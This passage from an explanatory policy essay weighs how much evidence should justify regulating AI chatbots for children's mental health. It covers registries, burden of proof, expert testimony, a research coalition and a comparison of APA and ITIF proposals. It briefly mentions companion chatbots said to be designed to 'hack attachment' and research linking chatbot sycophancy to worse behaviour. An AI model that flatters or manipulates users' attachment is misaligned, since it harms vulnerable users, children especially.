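The decision rule suggests that the threshold should also depend on the stakes and the downsides of the remedy. Testing a reminder on volunteers requires very little evidence of harm, while banning chatbots for every child in a country requires much more, even if a minister calls the ban a test. Australia's experience with its social media law suggests that such a test may be hard to interpret.

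### Two objections to lower standards

The first objection is that weak standards of evidence invite panic. Anyone can submit a report to VAERS, the US registry of health problems after vaccination, and campaigners have cited the number of reported deaths as if vaccines had caused them all. A registry of chatbot harms would be open to the same misuse, and news coverage would increase the number of reports even if harm had not increased. The registry could help by publishing, beside each entry, an estimate of how many such cases would occur without chatbots, though some journalists would leave it out.

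The second is that companies may be unable to meet a reversed burden of proof. Suppose a law required a chatbot company to show that its product does not cause one additional case of psychosis per 100,000 users a year, roughly the strict estimate from the survey of Astral Codex Ten readers. If 27 people in every 100,000 develop psychosis anyway, a trial would need about 43 million people in each group to reliably distinguish 27 cases from 28. No company could run a trial that large, so the law would amount to a ban.

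A fairer requirement would be to show that any harm is below an agreed size. A large company could easily recruit enough people to rule out an average increase in loneliness of 0.1 standard deviations. When a company cannot prove this for a rare illness, a regulator could still require it to report suspected cases and give independent researchers access to its logs.

### Who wants what for chatbots

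Mitch Prinstein, then the APA's chief of psychology, told a US Senate subcommittee in *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025) that "we don't need to wait for long-term studies to act". He based this on decades of research into how children develop through contact with other people. That research makes harm plausible, but it can't show how large a chatbot's effect is, and he treated the harm done by social media as more settled than it is. But most of his proposals would impose fairly small burdens, so the rule could justify them even at a low probability of harm.

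Other experts have also called for regulation. In January 2026, Thoma (2026), in *AI and children's mental health*, invited colleagues to sign an open letter to Congress that already had more than 950 signatories, including Prinstein and Jean Twenge. He warned that companion chatbots aim to "hack attachment". Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, describes a review of 12 studies of chatbots and robots that found meaningful bonds but no adequate evidence of true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. The letter may still be right about companies' aims, and a law against manipulative design would not depend on whether they succeed.

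Prinstein also helped set up the research coalition that Fairplay joined in February 2026. The coalition has since dropped the word "Harms" from its name. Psychologists, lawyers, parents and advocacy groups attended its first conference, at the University of North Carolina in October, according to *New org weighs AI's impact on mental health* (Chatterjee, 2026). SmarterArticles' *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (2026) reports that participants agreed on seven research areas, from mental illness and dependency to learning and child development.

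The same article quotes the conference's most alarming statement, "We are in a public health emergency". It came from Dalia Hashad of the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning group and partner in the event, rather than from one of the university's researchers. She added that even the companies don't understand the damage their products can do. If so, nobody knows how large the damage is, which is a good reason for urgent research but a poor one for a particular law. A workshop run by a World Health Organization partner used milder language, recommending that governments treat the use of generative AI as a public mental health concern.

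The best-known warning from the other side is *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), published by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. By August 2026, American states had nearly 100 chatbot bills, and Ambrose fears that legislators are copying failed social media policies. She urges them to avoid "moral panic" but also says that child suicides and other recent events show a clear need for effective regulation.

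| | Prinstein, for the APA | Ambrose, for ITIF |
|---|---|---|
| **Protection for minors** | Safest settings by default | Parental controls and an optional "child" setting on devices |
| **Testing** | Independent testing before release | Industry best practices |
| **Chatbots as therapists** | Illegal to pose as a licensed professional | Clear standards for licensed AI services |
| **Research** | Public money, independent scientists and access to company data | More funding |
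| **Ban for all minors** | Not among his recommendations | Opposed |

Prinstein and Ambrose disagree most about who should have to act. Prinstein's plan protects children unless someone changes the settings, while Ambrose's requires a parent to turn the protection on. Defaults matter because many parents never open the settings. Independent testing would cost more, but it could show how a chatbot replies to a suicidal child. Ambrose also advises legislators not to "scapegoat" sycophancy. That advice is hard to accept, since experiments link sycophancy to worse behaviour in quarrels, and companies can reduce sycophancy without taking chatbots away from anyone.

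Both sides have interests. ITIF's corporate supporters have included large technology companies. The APA speaks for more than 173,000 psychologists, students and affiliates, some of whom compete with chatbots for clients. Researchers gain grants and attention if the public believes there is an emergency. Fairplay campaigns for chatbot laws. Three other organisations involved in the coalition or its conference (the Center for Humane Technology, the Future of Life Institute and the Human Change Foundation) have endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which calls for humans to stay in charge of AI. These interests differ in scale because companies control most of the data that could show who is right, and campaigners have to ask them for it.
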